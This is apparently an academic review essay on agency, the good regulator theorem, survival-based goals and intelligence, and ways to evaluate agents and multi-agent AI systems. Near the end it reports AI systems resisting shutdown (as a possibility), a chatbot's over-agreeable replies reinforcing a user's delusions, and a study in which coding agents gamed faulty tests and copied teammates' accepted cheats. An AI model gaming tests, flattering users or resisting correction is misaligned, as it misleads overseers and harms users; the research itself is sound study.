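According to the internal model principle, a related result in control theory, a controller that cancels disturbances perfectly must, under certain assumptions, reproduce the dynamics that generate them. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) found at least one of these assumptions hard to justify. Thobani objects that even this stronger definition of a model covers a bicycle's suspension spring, because the spring's length corresponds exactly to the height of the ground under the wheel. On Thobani's account, a model must make predictions that an agent can use, and the spring makes no predictions.

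### A good regulator theorem for embodied agents

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start from the coupled system instead. The agent's internal state $x$ determines its action $r(x)$. The environment, in state $y$, responds to the action by moving to a new state $y'$ and producing a sensor value $s$, which changes the agent's internal state to $u(x, s)$. Agent and environment together form a closed system with states $(x, y)$.

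The good set $G$ contains the joint states that count as successful. For a thermostat, these might be the states where the room is between 19 and 25 degrees, and for an organism, the states where its essential variables are within their limits. A regulating set $R$ is a non-empty, forward-closed set inside $G$, so a system that starts in $R$ stays in $G$ forever. Virgo and colleagues call the agent a good regulator if it has at least one regulating set. They don't require the agent to be simple, to see everything or to be as successful as possible.

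The belief map lists, for each internal state, the environment states that go with it in $R$:

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

We then interpret an agent in state $x$ as believing that the environment is in one of the states in $\psi(x)$. This is a belief about what is possible, without any probabilities. For the interpretation to make sense, the beliefs must change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the environment is in a set $B$, takes action $a$ and then observes $s$ can infer that its new state is in

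$$\text{update}(B, a, s) = \{\, y' : \text{some } y \in B \text{ leads to } y' \text{ and } s \text{ under action } a \,\}$$

The map is consistent if the agent's next belief contains everything in this set. The belief may contain more than this set, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget things it no longer needs.

The proof that $\psi$ is consistent takes only a few lines:

1. $R$ is forward-closed, so if $(x, y)$ is in $R$, then the next joint state, $(u(x, s), y')$, is in $R$ too.
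2. By the definition of $\psi$, this means that if $y$ is in $\psi(x)$, then $y'$ is in $\psi(u(x, s))$.
3. The set of all $y'$ that can follow from $\psi(x)$ together with a particular sensor value $s$ is $\text{update}(\psi(x), r(x), s)$.
4. This whole set is therefore contained in the next belief, $\psi(u(x, s))$, as consistency requires.

The steps also work backwards, so a consistent belief map always defines a forward-closed set. Goals can also be translated. In each internal state, the agent wants the environment to be in one of the states that $G$ pairs with that internal state. Since $R$ is a subset of $G$, an agent with these beliefs always believes that its goal is satisfied and will remain so.

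Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies to every good regulator, including those that regulate their own bodies and sense little of their surroundings. It covers only deterministic systems that change in steps, and they say extending it to systems involving chance is not straightforward.

### The forager's beliefs

We can apply the theorem to the forager that walks away from the food when it has 3 or more units of energy and otherwise walks back. Its internal state is its energy, the environment's state is its distance from the food, and its only sensor tells it whether it has just found food. The good set contains every joint state in which it has some energy left. For the regulating set, we can use the five states from which this forager survives. The belief map then follows:

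| Energy | Attributed belief about distance | Move | Next belief if it finds no food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | away | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | away | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | towards the food | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | towards the food | none |

At energy 2, the forager learns from its sensor. A step towards the food would reach it from distance 1, so if the step finds nothing, the forager must have started from distance 2, and its belief narrows to distance 1. At energy 3 it forgets something. A step away from distance 1 must lead to distance 2, but the forager's next belief also allows for distance 1. At energy 1 it is certain that the next step will reach food. If it finds none, no belief is consistent with what it has observed, and the forager is dead.

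These beliefs are true only if the forager starts in the regulating set. With energy 3 at distance 2, it walks further away as if it were at distance 1, and dies. When a headwind slows its return, the real environment has no safe states and so no regulating set. But Virgo and colleagues allow the agent's model to differ from its actual environment, so we can still interpret the forager as believing that the air is still, which explains why it turns back too late. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) makes the same distinction in a version with probabilities and rewards, where an agent's beliefs have to be consistent but not correct.

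The beliefs also depend on which regulating set the observer picks, even when the forager and its world stay the same. The forager's usual four-step cycle is a regulating set on its own. If we use this cycle instead of all five surviving states, the belief at energy 2 becomes "distance 2". The forager then always knows exactly where it is, and its sensor never gives it new information.

A policy that survives from more starting states can have vaguer beliefs. The forager that always walks straight to the food and stays there survives from all 11 states in the kernel. If we use all of them as the regulating set, it believes at energy 4 only that the food is between 0 and 4 steps away, because the "belief" at each energy is the list of distances from which the forager will survive. An agent interpreted in this way believes, in effect, that it is somewhere safe. It still believes this if it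 starts outside the regulating set, where the belief is false.

### Doorstops and detectives

A doorstop also satisfies the theorem, though many people would hesitate to say it has beliefs. It has one internal state, it does nothing, and it may succeed in holding a door open. We can therefore interpret it as believing, whatever happens, that the door is in one of the states in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial because the belief never changes. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, who looks for clues and rules out suspects one by one. The detective's internal state changes with the evidence and affects what evidence turns up next.

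This is how they account for agents in artificial life research that seem to manage without a model, such as Beer's circle-catching disc. The theorem still applies to these agents, but the models it attributes to them may be more or less trivial. The forager falls in between. During its four-step cycle, an observer who knows its energy can work out its exact distance from the food. Without that information, the observer could only narrow the distance down to 0, 1 or 2. The doorstop's internal state never changes, so it carries no information about the door.

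*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives an even more general result. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. In the paper's framework, a system behaves as if it had certain beliefs and a certain goal if its policy is optimal for an imagined environment. That environment contains a success signal, which the system may not be able to see, and an optimal policy maximises the chance that success occurs at least once.

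McGregor and colleagues found that every system has an interpretation of this kind. One that always works places the system in an environment where success is impossible, so no policy is better than any other. If the system behaves deterministically, there is also an environment in which only that behaviour is optimal, because any departure from it makes success permanently impossible. Random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal, because it mixes several deterministic policies that would each do just as well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the full mathematical treatment.

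The beliefs this framework attributes to an agent can also differ from what a sensible observer would conclude. If you need only one message to get through, and the one you sent had a 90% chance of arriving, you should design the second for the case in which the first was lost, since otherwise it makes no difference. You would then act as if you were certain that the first had failed, although you think it probably arrived. McGregor and colleagues therefore let the attributed beliefs update on both the evidence and the assumption that the agent has not yet succeeded. This rule still fails for some agents with limited memory.

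### What a translation proves

If every system can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals, then finding such an interpretation for a particular system doesn't show that it is an agent. McGregor and colleagues concede that it would rarely be useful to explain a system's behaviour by saying it believes any other behaviour would fail. They also say that their framework can't identify which interpretations are better or more natural. The same difficulty arises when someone fits a utility function to a falling rock. Biehl and Virgo note that even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation that includes actions, although those actions exist only in the interpretation.

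Virgo and colleagues argue that the observer's choices are nevertheless not arbitrary, because the patterns in the dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real. The forager supports this, since its belief map is determined once we have fixed its boundary, its good set and its regulating set. But we learn nothing new about the forager from the theorem, because to write down its beliefs we first had to know its policy and the environment's rule and work out which states it survives from. The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues is more informative because it lets us recover facts about the environment from the policy alone, although it applies only to agents that can pursue many goals.

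The translation is most useful when it summarises the dynamics in a way that remains accurate in new situations. "It behaves as if the air were still" is much shorter than a list of the headwind's effects on every starting state. It also suggests an experiment to test whether the forager turns back earlier when given a way to sense the wind. If it still turned back at energy 2, it would have a consistent interpretation, but we would have learned that its "belief" about the wind was only a fixed habit. The corresponding description of the doorstop is longer than "it is heavy and stays where it is" and predicts nothing more.

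## Can survival supply goals and define intelligence?

The forager's good set contains every state in which it has energy left, but an observer chose that set and could have chosen another. Enactivists, who hold that minds develop out of the way living things maintain themselves, argue that an organism has its own good set whether or not anyone is observing it. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) objected to a custom, dating back to Kant, of treating purpose in organisms as something observers add. They held that value is a real biological feature, inseparable from the process by which an organism establishes itself as an individual.

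Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, set out the argument using two properties, autonomy and adaptivity. In an autonomous system, each process enables at least one other and would break down without support from at least one other. A cell's chemistry and membrane form such a system because each maintains the other. Anything that enters the cell either helps this network to continue or harms it, which gives the cell a standard of good and bad that doesn't depend on anyone knowing about cells.

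Ezequiel Di Paolo defines adaptivity as the ability to act on that standard. When an adaptive system gets close enough to the limits of survival, it distinguishes changes that move it towards them from changes that move it away, and reverses the first kind. A bacterium does this when it swims towards food and away from poisons. The forager that turns back at energy 2 also reverses a trend towards death, but it doesn't build its legs or its decision rule out of what it eats. Its energy is only a number that the modeller decided should be fatal at zero.

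On this view, a designed reward is someone else's standard. The can-collecting robot gets a reward of −3 when its battery runs flat because a designer chose that number. But the origin of a goal can't be the whole difference, since evolution gave bacteria their attraction to sugar, and people get many of their goals from parents and teachers. A better contrast is what happens to the system when it fails. A bacterium that never finds food stops existing, while a chess program that loses every game is still intact. If an engineer built a robot that fell apart unless it kept succeeding, an enactivist could say that the standard was the robot's own, even though the engineer had intended it.

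One difficulty is showing that what keeps a system going is also good for it. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but it isn't adaptive, because it does nothing to find more when the wax runs low. An adaptive system does regulate itself, but it doesn't follow that dying is bad for it. A critic can accept all the biology and still say that the system only behaves as if dying were bad for it.

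Survival also leaves most choices open. A forager that likes to eat and one that likes to walk have the same viability kernel, so we can't use the kernel to judge which of them is doing well. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that norms can also come from habits, because a habit such as morning coffee is a pattern of behaviour that sustains itself. This would explain many more goals, but smoking, another of their examples, sustains itself while damaging the smoker's body. The habit and the body then supply opposite standards, and we can't choose between them on the basis of self-maintenance alone.

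### What a reward can express

Some reinforcement learning researchers also have doubts about reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that their field rests on three assumptions it rarely examines. One is that researchers should focus on environments. The field has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but none of an agent. Abel and colleagues' complaint is the opposite of the system-centric one, because they want a better theory of agents.

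Another assumption is that learning means finding a solution. A program learning backgammon, for example, can stop once it has found a very good policy. Abel and colleagues would rather treat learning as adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving and may never reach a final answer. They leave open how to measure progress if there is no best policy to compare against.

The remaining assumption is the reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues treated a goal as a set of preferences over outcomes, and proved that a suitable reward exists if and only if those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth about how delay affects those preferences.

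Abel and colleagues question whether goals always satisfy these axioms. Completeness requires an agent to prefer a walk on the beach, prefer breakfast, or be indifferent between them. We can test for indifference, because a small improvement to either option should settle an indifferent agent's choice. Someone who still can't choose when the breakfast comes with a free coffee seems to find the options incomparable. Abel and colleagues recommend that researchers know what reward rules out and consider other ways to describe goals, without concluding that they should abandon reward.

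### From reward to evolution to chemistry

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, offer an alternative to each assumption. They describe adaptation as driven by two processes, one that improves performance at a known task and one that produces variety without a target. The second occurs when organisms escape competition by moving into a new niche, or change their surroundings, creating new problems for one another. In computer versions of the second process, a candidate often has to pass only a minimal criterion, such as surviving. It gets no extra credit for passing by a wide margin, so survival acts as a limit and the process maximises nothing.

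They then argue that the goals of living things violate two of the axioms. They say completeness fails because organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking. They seem right that there is no common ranking, but completeness concerns one agent's preferences over outcomes. A grasshopper could have complete preferences even if there is no way to rank grasshoppers against grass.

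The case against independence is stronger. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death to at most 1%. Foraging brings 10 units of food with a 2% risk, and staying home brings no food with no risk. If the animal must choose one, it has to stay home. But if it tosses a coin to decide, it gets 5 units on average with a 1% risk, which is allowed and better than staying. These preferences violate independence, which requires an agent that prefers staying to foraging to also prefer staying to an even mixture of the two. No reward can reproduce them, because the expected reward of the mixture is halfway between those of the two options, so it can't exceed both.

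This proves that some goals involving survival don't fit into a reward, but not that animals have such goals. The example depends on a fixed ceiling on risk, which a lethal limit on energy or temperature doesn't create. An animal that always accepts slightly more danger for enough extra food can satisfy independence. Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features of the world, whereas in the standard theory they all carry the same signal. This would fit an animal with several separate goals, though its brain might still combine them when it acts.

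Hamidi and Deacon's larger question is where rewards come from. In artificial agents, an engineer supplies the rewards, so they call the agents' norms borrowed. Adding a drive such as curiosity only replaces one designed objective with another. In animals, rewards might come from the need to keep variables such as temperature near a set point, and evolution might supply the set points. But evolution can't start until there are things that survive and reproduce, so it can't explain the first such things.

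Hamidi and Deacon look for the end of this chain in thermodynamics. Many physical systems maintain an orderly pattern by using up a source of energy. A flame or a convection cell uses it up as fast as it can, which shortens the time the pattern lasts. Deacon's theory of autogenesis combines two such processes so that each limits the other. Catalysts speed up one another's production, and the same reactions produce molecules that assemble into a shell around them. The shell keeps the catalysts together and stops the reaction from running away. If the shell breaks, the catalysts can react again and rebuild it. Hamidi and Deacon count this system as a minimal agent that acts on its own behalf, because it can succeed or fail at persisting.

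A sandcastle can also fail to persist, so the repair must be what matters. Repair makes it natural to call the broken shell a problem for the system, but the critic of the enactive argument can give the same reply, and more chemistry won't answer it. Hamidi and Deacon admit that they haven't shown how anything similar would produce evolution-like learning in a brain, or how to get from minimal agency to human agency, but they claim that any satisfying theory of agents needs this minimal agency. Their history of rewards in living things may be right, but it doesn't establish that every agent must have the same history.

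### Would a vulnerable machine care?

If it is so important for an agent to have something to lose, engineers could try building machines that do. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) recommends making the agent part of its environment, so that damage can change its sensors, movements and even its policy. It also recommends giving the agent states it can never leave. Most simulations have no such states, because an agent that "dies" starts the next episode.

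Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a mortal agent does best by keeping its options open. They use a measure called empowerment, roughly how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. In a world without chance, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. Over one step, a dead forager can reach only one state (0 bits), a forager at the food can reach two (1 bit), and one at distance 1 with 3 units of energy can reach three (1.58 bits).

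Suppose a forager starts at the food and always moves to a state with as much empowerment as possible. It soon wanders off, but it never starves, even though it gets no reward for surviving. When it is at distance 1 with its last unit of energy, moving to the food leaves it two possible next states and dying leaves only one, so it eats. But from distance 4 with full energy, its three moves all lead to states with three options, although two of the moves are fatal. It would have to look several steps ahead to see the difference, which is why Christov-Moore and colleagues stress long horizons.

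They also expect long horizons to encourage causal learning and cooperation. An agent that wants to keep its options open for a long time needs to know what causes what, and this knowledge remains useful when circumstances change. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so it has a reason to help those it depends on. They cite simulations in which agents that used their internal bodily states to choose between policies did better than standard agents, especially in complex environments. These results suggest that monitoring its own condition helps an agent, but they don't show that the agent has to be mortal.

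In one experiment they cite, however, vulnerability wasn't enough to produce care. Two agents each had to keep their own variables within limits to survive. Agents that could only observe their partner's condition didn't help. They helped only when the experimenters made the partner's condition part of the agent's own drive. The care therefore came from the design, and Hamidi and Deacon would have to call it borrowed.

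An agent's help is also only as reliable as its dependence on those it helps. If two foragers find only enough food for one, each can keep more options open by eating first. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that such behaviour often backfires in the long run because it leaves everyone with fewer possible futures. They acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They suggest that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, but they do not test this.

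### The case against the agent paradigm

Others would stop building AI around agents. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) distinguish three classes of system. Agentic systems, such as assistants built on language models, seem to have autonomy and goals. Agential systems produce and maintain themselves, which only organisms currently do. Non-agentic systems are tools that do not seem to have agency.

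Gardner and Baulin argue that definitions of an agent are so loose that thermostats and even soap bubbles can qualify, and that researchers model agents too closely on people. A language model works by multiplying large arrays of numbers, and they think that describing it as having beliefs and plans adds nothing precise. They would study self-organisation, continuous interaction with the environment and materials that compute.

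Their use of "agential" is also inconsistent. At first it refers to organisms that produce themselves, and later to any system whose intelligence emerges from many interacting parts. A swarm of simple robots could be agential in the later sense but not in the earlier one, since the robots don't build or repair themselves. An argument that agency requires self-production therefore doesn't support building swarms.

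It is also hasty to dismiss beliefs and plans just because the underlying operations are mathematical. A list of a model's multiplications can be complete, but nobody can tell from it how the model will handle an unfamiliar task without running them. Someone who describes the model as trying to prove a theorem can at least roughly predict what it will do. Gardner and Baulin accept that agent models are useful in this way, particularly for designing how people and AI systems interact.

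Gardner and Baulin also offer quantitative evidence that the paradigm is in crisis. They used a tool called the Discovery Engine to turn their own literature review into a network of 98 concepts in six categories, joined wherever the literature linked them. They ranked the concepts by PageRank, which gives a concept a high score when other high-scoring concepts link to it. Criticisms were one of the two most influential categories in each of three periods, and they conclude that criticisms have become more central than the idea of an agent.

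The network can show which ideas writers discuss together and may help someone find neglected combinations. But a link counts the same whether a paper endorses an idea or refutes it, so the network can't establish whether the criticisms are correct. The results also depend on the choice of literature, and a review of doubts about agents will overrepresent those doubts. The most influential concept in the network was agents based on language models, which gives little reason to think researchers are abandoning the paradigm. A better test would be whether systems designed without the idea of an agent outperform those designed with it.

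### Rocks, tardigrades and self-sacrifice

Survival might still define intelligence even if it doesn't supply every goal. In the simplest version, a system is intelligent to the extent that it stays within its limits. A granite boulder can do that for millions of years, though like the doorstop it does nothing. Requiring the system to actively maintain itself, as enactivists do, would exclude the boulder.

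In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) objects that definitions based on adapting to an environment still include organisms that few people would call intelligent. Bacteria adapt, some viruses can infect several species, and tardigrades (microscopic animals) can withstand freezing and extreme pressure. Saying that bacteria have a little intelligence and people have a lot doesn't answer the objection if the amount depends on how many environments an organism can survive in. By that measure, a tardigrade could easily beat a person, because an organism can survive through toughness rather than intelligence.

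Definitions of this kind remain popular. Chen cites a 2018 survey in which 56% of respondents endorsed one by the AI researcher Pei Wang, more than endorsed any of the eight alternatives. Wang's definition avoids part of the problem because it concerns how well an information-processing system adapts when its knowledge and resources are insufficient, and doesn't require the system to succeed. It defines intelligence as a way of coping, and survival is one possible result.

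Chen also objects that adaptation overemphasises the present environment and neglects planning. This is less convincing against viability theory, because the viability kernel is defined over the whole future, so a forager that plans its return before it is hungry does better than one that reacts at the last moment.

Self-sacrifice is harder to accommodate because, as Chen points out, people sometimes regard it as intelligent although the individual doesn't survive. A honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder may save its colony, so we could say that the colony is the system whose survival counts. Similarly, a person who dies rescuing strangers may help a community to survive. But if we choose the larger system only after seeing who benefited, survival no longer explains the act. And if the strangers die as well, the attempt may still have been sensible, given what the rescuer knew. We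 have to know that the rescuer's goal was to save them to judge how intelligently the person acted.

### Intelligence without anything at stake

Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence doesn't require survival limits. They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. In their view, survival is just one difficult, long-lasting goal. Organisms need intelligence to achieve it, but a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could require intelligence too.

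According to Ma and Narayanan, intelligence requires grounding, which connects symbols to something outside them in a consistent way. Unlike a program that only predicts text, an agent with a goal needs grounding, because patterns among symbols don't determine which states are better than others. To learn about causes, the agent also has to act and see what happens, but it can do all of this without a body.

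Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that browses the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. A human gives it the goal of earning a certain amount of money by a deadline, and afterwards helps only by following the model's instructions. The model could sell software or data processing, compare the returns and expand whatever worked best. Its goal would come from the human, but Ma and Narayanan don't see this as a problem, because they regard the ability to invent new goals as a feature of human intelligence that intelligence in general doesn't need. An enactivist would reject that definition, and Ma and Narayanan accept that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

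Another weakness of their thought experiment is that it assumes the model has abundant computing power and energy at almost no cost. This removes the scarcity that, on the opposing view, makes intelligence necessary. They answer the objection that computers have bodies by saying that a computer's physical form doesn't influence its computations. That is a fair idealisation while the hardware works, but an embedded agent might have to take power cuts into account.

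A recent mathematical proof provides an actual case. In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an AI system proved the conjecture in 2026 and that human experts have since worked through and understood the proof. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run.

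The mathematical task did not require the model to keep any variable within limits, and failing would not have starved or damaged it. Companies retire models that perform badly, so one could say the model's survival was at stake, but a company keeps a model because it can solve problems. The ability explains the survival, and we can recognise the ability without knowing whether the company will keep the model.

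A proponent of the system-centric view can reply that the model didn't succeed alone. PSI's researchers chose the problem and built the surrounding system. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the result. The proof builds on earlier ideas from mathematicians such as Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed compared with the model. So there is a good case for treating the successful system as larger than the model, and that larger system included living people.

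This reply supports the system-centric view of what to model, but it gives much less support to survival as the standard of success. The proof succeeded because it was valid, and it would have been equally valid if PSI had gone bankrupt the next day. We need a standard from mathematics even when we judge the larger system.

The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute, because every machine has people somewhere in its history. If a model proved a theorem without PSI's system, a defender of the reply could point to the people who wrote the training data, and then to the people who run the power station. To make the reply testable, its defenders have to specify in advance which parts matter and predict what would happen without them.

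We can test part of the survival view by looking at what happens when a machine takes over a mathematician's role. A human mathematician is mortal and relies on colleagues, libraries and other people's theorems. In the Aaronson-Ambainis case, a machine with no survival limits of its own took over the search for a proof, with much of the usual support still in place, and the search succeeded. This is strong evidence against the claim that whatever does the reasoning must have its own survival at stake.

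A second case suggests that the particular surroundings may not matter much either. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Mathematicians had conjectured this since the 1970s. The proofs gave slightly different bounds, so the results weren't identical. However, the two companies' surroundings had a lot in common, including the human mathematics that led up to the problem.

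People had posed both problems, so these results leave open the weaker claim that some part of the system must be alive. A defender could make that claim falsifiable by predicting that no system without living parts will ever find a worthwhile problem of its own, solve it and check the answer. But if the defender would respond to such a system by pointing to the people who built it, no result could count against the claim.

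## Testing the agent alone or the system it acts in

The agent-centric and system-centric views differ in what a test should hold fixed, vary and score. On the agent-centric view, an evaluator holds the agent fixed, puts it in many environments and scores how well it achieves its goals, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. On the system-centric view, the evaluator keeps agents, people, tools and surroundings together, varies the starting state, the disturbances and the connections between the parts, and scores whether the whole stays within its limits. McShaffrey and Beer run this kind of test when they map which starting states end in death.

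The choice of what to test affects how people respond to a bad result. If the forager that turns back at energy 2 dies in a headwind, an agent-centric evaluator will look for a better forager, while a system-centric one might also consider adding a windbreak.

### Three measures

Three recent measures differ mainly in what they vary:

| Measure | Held fixed | Varied | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive reach | the agent's policy | the environment | average chance of success |
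| Agency | the environment | the agent's policy | change in expected viability |
| Semantic information | the rules of both | how well the agent's state matches its environment | loss of viability |

Adaptive reach is Djordjevic's measure of capability:

$$A(\pi;\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mu}\big[S_e(\pi)\big]$$

$S_e(\pi)$ is the probability that system $\pi$ stays viable or reaches its goal in environment $e$, and $\mu$ is the weighting over environments. Suppose two foragers start at the food, and the air is still in 80% of environments and there is a headwind in the rest. The first forager turns back at energy 2 and survives only in still air, so its reach is 0.8. The second turns back at energy 3 and survives in both conditions, so its reach is 1. If 90% of environments had a headwind, the first forager's reach would drop to 0.1.

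Djordjevic illustrates the measure with three simulated agents that choose an action after seeing two bits, only one of which matters. The first agent learns the rule, the second memorises every combination, and the third memorises only the irrelevant bit. The first two were always right in training, but across 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant information, the first had a reach of 1.00 and the second 0.54. The third was right half the time in training but had a reach of 0, because Djordjevic set the threshold for viability at 0.8.

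The measure of agency in *Cognition spaces* varies the policy instead. Agency is the sensitivity of expected total viability, $J$, to that policy:

$$\mathcal{A} = \left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi}\right|, \qquad\qquad J(\pi) = \int_0^T \mathbb{E}_\pi[V_t]\,dt$$

Here $V_t$ is the system's distance from death or breakdown at time $t$, and $T$ is the length of the period. We can use the forager's energy as $V_t$ and sum it over ten steps. Suppose a forager has one unit of energy left and is at distance 1 from the food. With probability $p$ it walks to the food and stays there, and otherwise it stands still and dies. Its expected total is $40p$, so its agency is 40. A forager with one unit of energy at distance 3 from the food has an agency of 0, because it will die whatever it does. A forager that cannot starve also has an agency of 0.

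This measures how much the policy matters, not how good it is, so the forager scores 40 whether $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. The score can also depend on how we write the policy down. Suppose a machine's total viability is $10 - (s-3)^2$, where $s$ is its speed. At the ideal speed of 3 the derivative is zero, so the machine seems to have no agency, even though a speed of 5 would lower its viability by 4 units. Describing the policy as a probability for each speed removes the problem, as does comparing the best available policy with the worst.

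*Cognition spaces* rates artificial systems low on agency because people can copy, pause or restart them without loss, so little of their continued existence depends on what they do. This is a reasonable use of the measure, but a system with a low score can still be very skilled.

### Scrambling what an agent knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, disrupt the match between an agent and its environment without changing either. One of their examples is a bird that remembers where it has hidden its food. If someone moved such birds to randomly chosen forests, every bird would still have a good memory and every forest would still contain food, but more birds would die within a year. Swapping rocks between fields or moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean would make almost no difference to how long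 they last.

The value of the information is the viability lost when the scrambling is complete:

$$\Delta V = V(p) - V(\hat p_{\text{full}})$$

$V(p)$ is the viability at the end of the period with the original pairing of agents and environments, and $V(\hat p_{\text{full}})$ is the viability after random pairing. The value can be negative, as it is for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

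Much of what an agent knows may be irrelevant to its survival. To find the part that matters, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble as much as they can without changing viability, and count the information left:

$$S = \min_\phi I_\phi(X_0; Y_0) \;\text{ such that }\; V(\hat p_\phi) = V(p), \qquad\qquad \eta = \frac{S}{I(X_0;Y_0)}$$

$I(X_0;Y_0)$ is the number of bits that the agent's initial state carries about the environment's initial state. The function $\phi$ merges environments so that the agent can no longer tell them apart. $S$ is the semantic information, and $\eta$ is the share of the agent's information that is semantic.

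In their worked example, an agent stands in the middle of five places in a row, one of which contains food. It knows which one, walks towards it, and eats as soon as it is within one place of the food. It therefore starts with $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. If the food is in any of the three middle places, the agent can eat without moving, so it doesn't need to tell those places apart. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between:

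$$0.2\log_2 5 + 0.2\log_2 5 + 0.6\log_2\tfrac{5}{3} \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

So about 59% of its information is semantic. If it walked to a random place instead, it would miss the food 24% of the time.

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated forager moving around a plane, and gradually made its sense of direction less accurate. Its expected lifetime hardly changed until the errors passed a threshold, then fell sharply. The threshold depends only on how far the forager can sense food and how far it can reach. If it senses food from twice as far away as it can reach, errors of up to 30 degrees have very little effect on its lifetime, since it still passes close enough to collect the food. The same threshold appeared with four search strategies. *The Physics of Life* (2025) proposes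 similar experiments with synthetic cells and with artificial particles that process information.

This is the most system-centric of the measures, because it tests a relation between agent and environment. The scientist still has to choose the boundary, the period and the viability function. The period matters because a bird's memory of its food stores may contribute almost nothing to its viability over an hour. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use low entropy as their viability function, but acknowledge that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could score well without remaining the same thing. They suggest choosing the boundary and the period that maximise semantic information, which might allow agents to be detected automatically. The scientist would still have to choose the viability function.

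### Capabilities and risks from interaction

In the position paper *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers focus too much on what individual models can do, and therefore underestimate both the capabilities and the risks of systems in which models use tools and work with people and each other. They build on Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agents to define functional agency. A system has functional agency if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. Their main claim is that a whole system can have a high degree of functional agency even if each part has little.

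Miehling and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. An agent with tools can learn what causes what by trying things out and comparing the results with its predictions. Agents that tell each other how confident they are can notice mistakes that each would miss alone. Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from research on people, and the paper presents them as possibilities that designers would have to work for. It gives good reasons to look for such effects but doesn't show how large they are.

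When one agent divides up a task and gives part of it to another, the two together set some of their own goals, even though each only decides how to carry out the goal it received. Suppose a person asks an agent to organise a conference cheaply. The agent tells a second agent to minimise hotel costs, and the second tells a third to find the lowest price. The third might book a hotel that wheelchair users can't enter. Each instruction follows sensibly from the one before, but the original request constrains each step less than the last.

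Miehling and colleagues also warn that many low-risk decisions can add up to a large risk. If each of 1,000 decisions independently had a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm would be 63%. An evaluator could calculate that from tests of a single agent, but testing the system becomes more important when one mistake makes the next more likely.

Interaction with people can have the same effect. *Cognition spaces* describes a person who becomes over-attached to a chatbot that constantly encourages them, and the exchange strengthens their delusions. Each reply might be only slightly too agreeable, so a test that scored replies one at a time could miss the problem.

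### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how AI agents influence each other when they write code. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each programming problem came with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code written to suit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by reporting the fault or submitting correct code and failing, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

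Vaid preregistered 17 experiments, fixing their design and analysis in advance, and ran them with 20,111 agents from six leading models. An "agent" here is one session with a model, but a session of several rounds counts once for each round. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounted for 16,129 of the agents.

When they worked alone, 7% of this model's agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether each submission was accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

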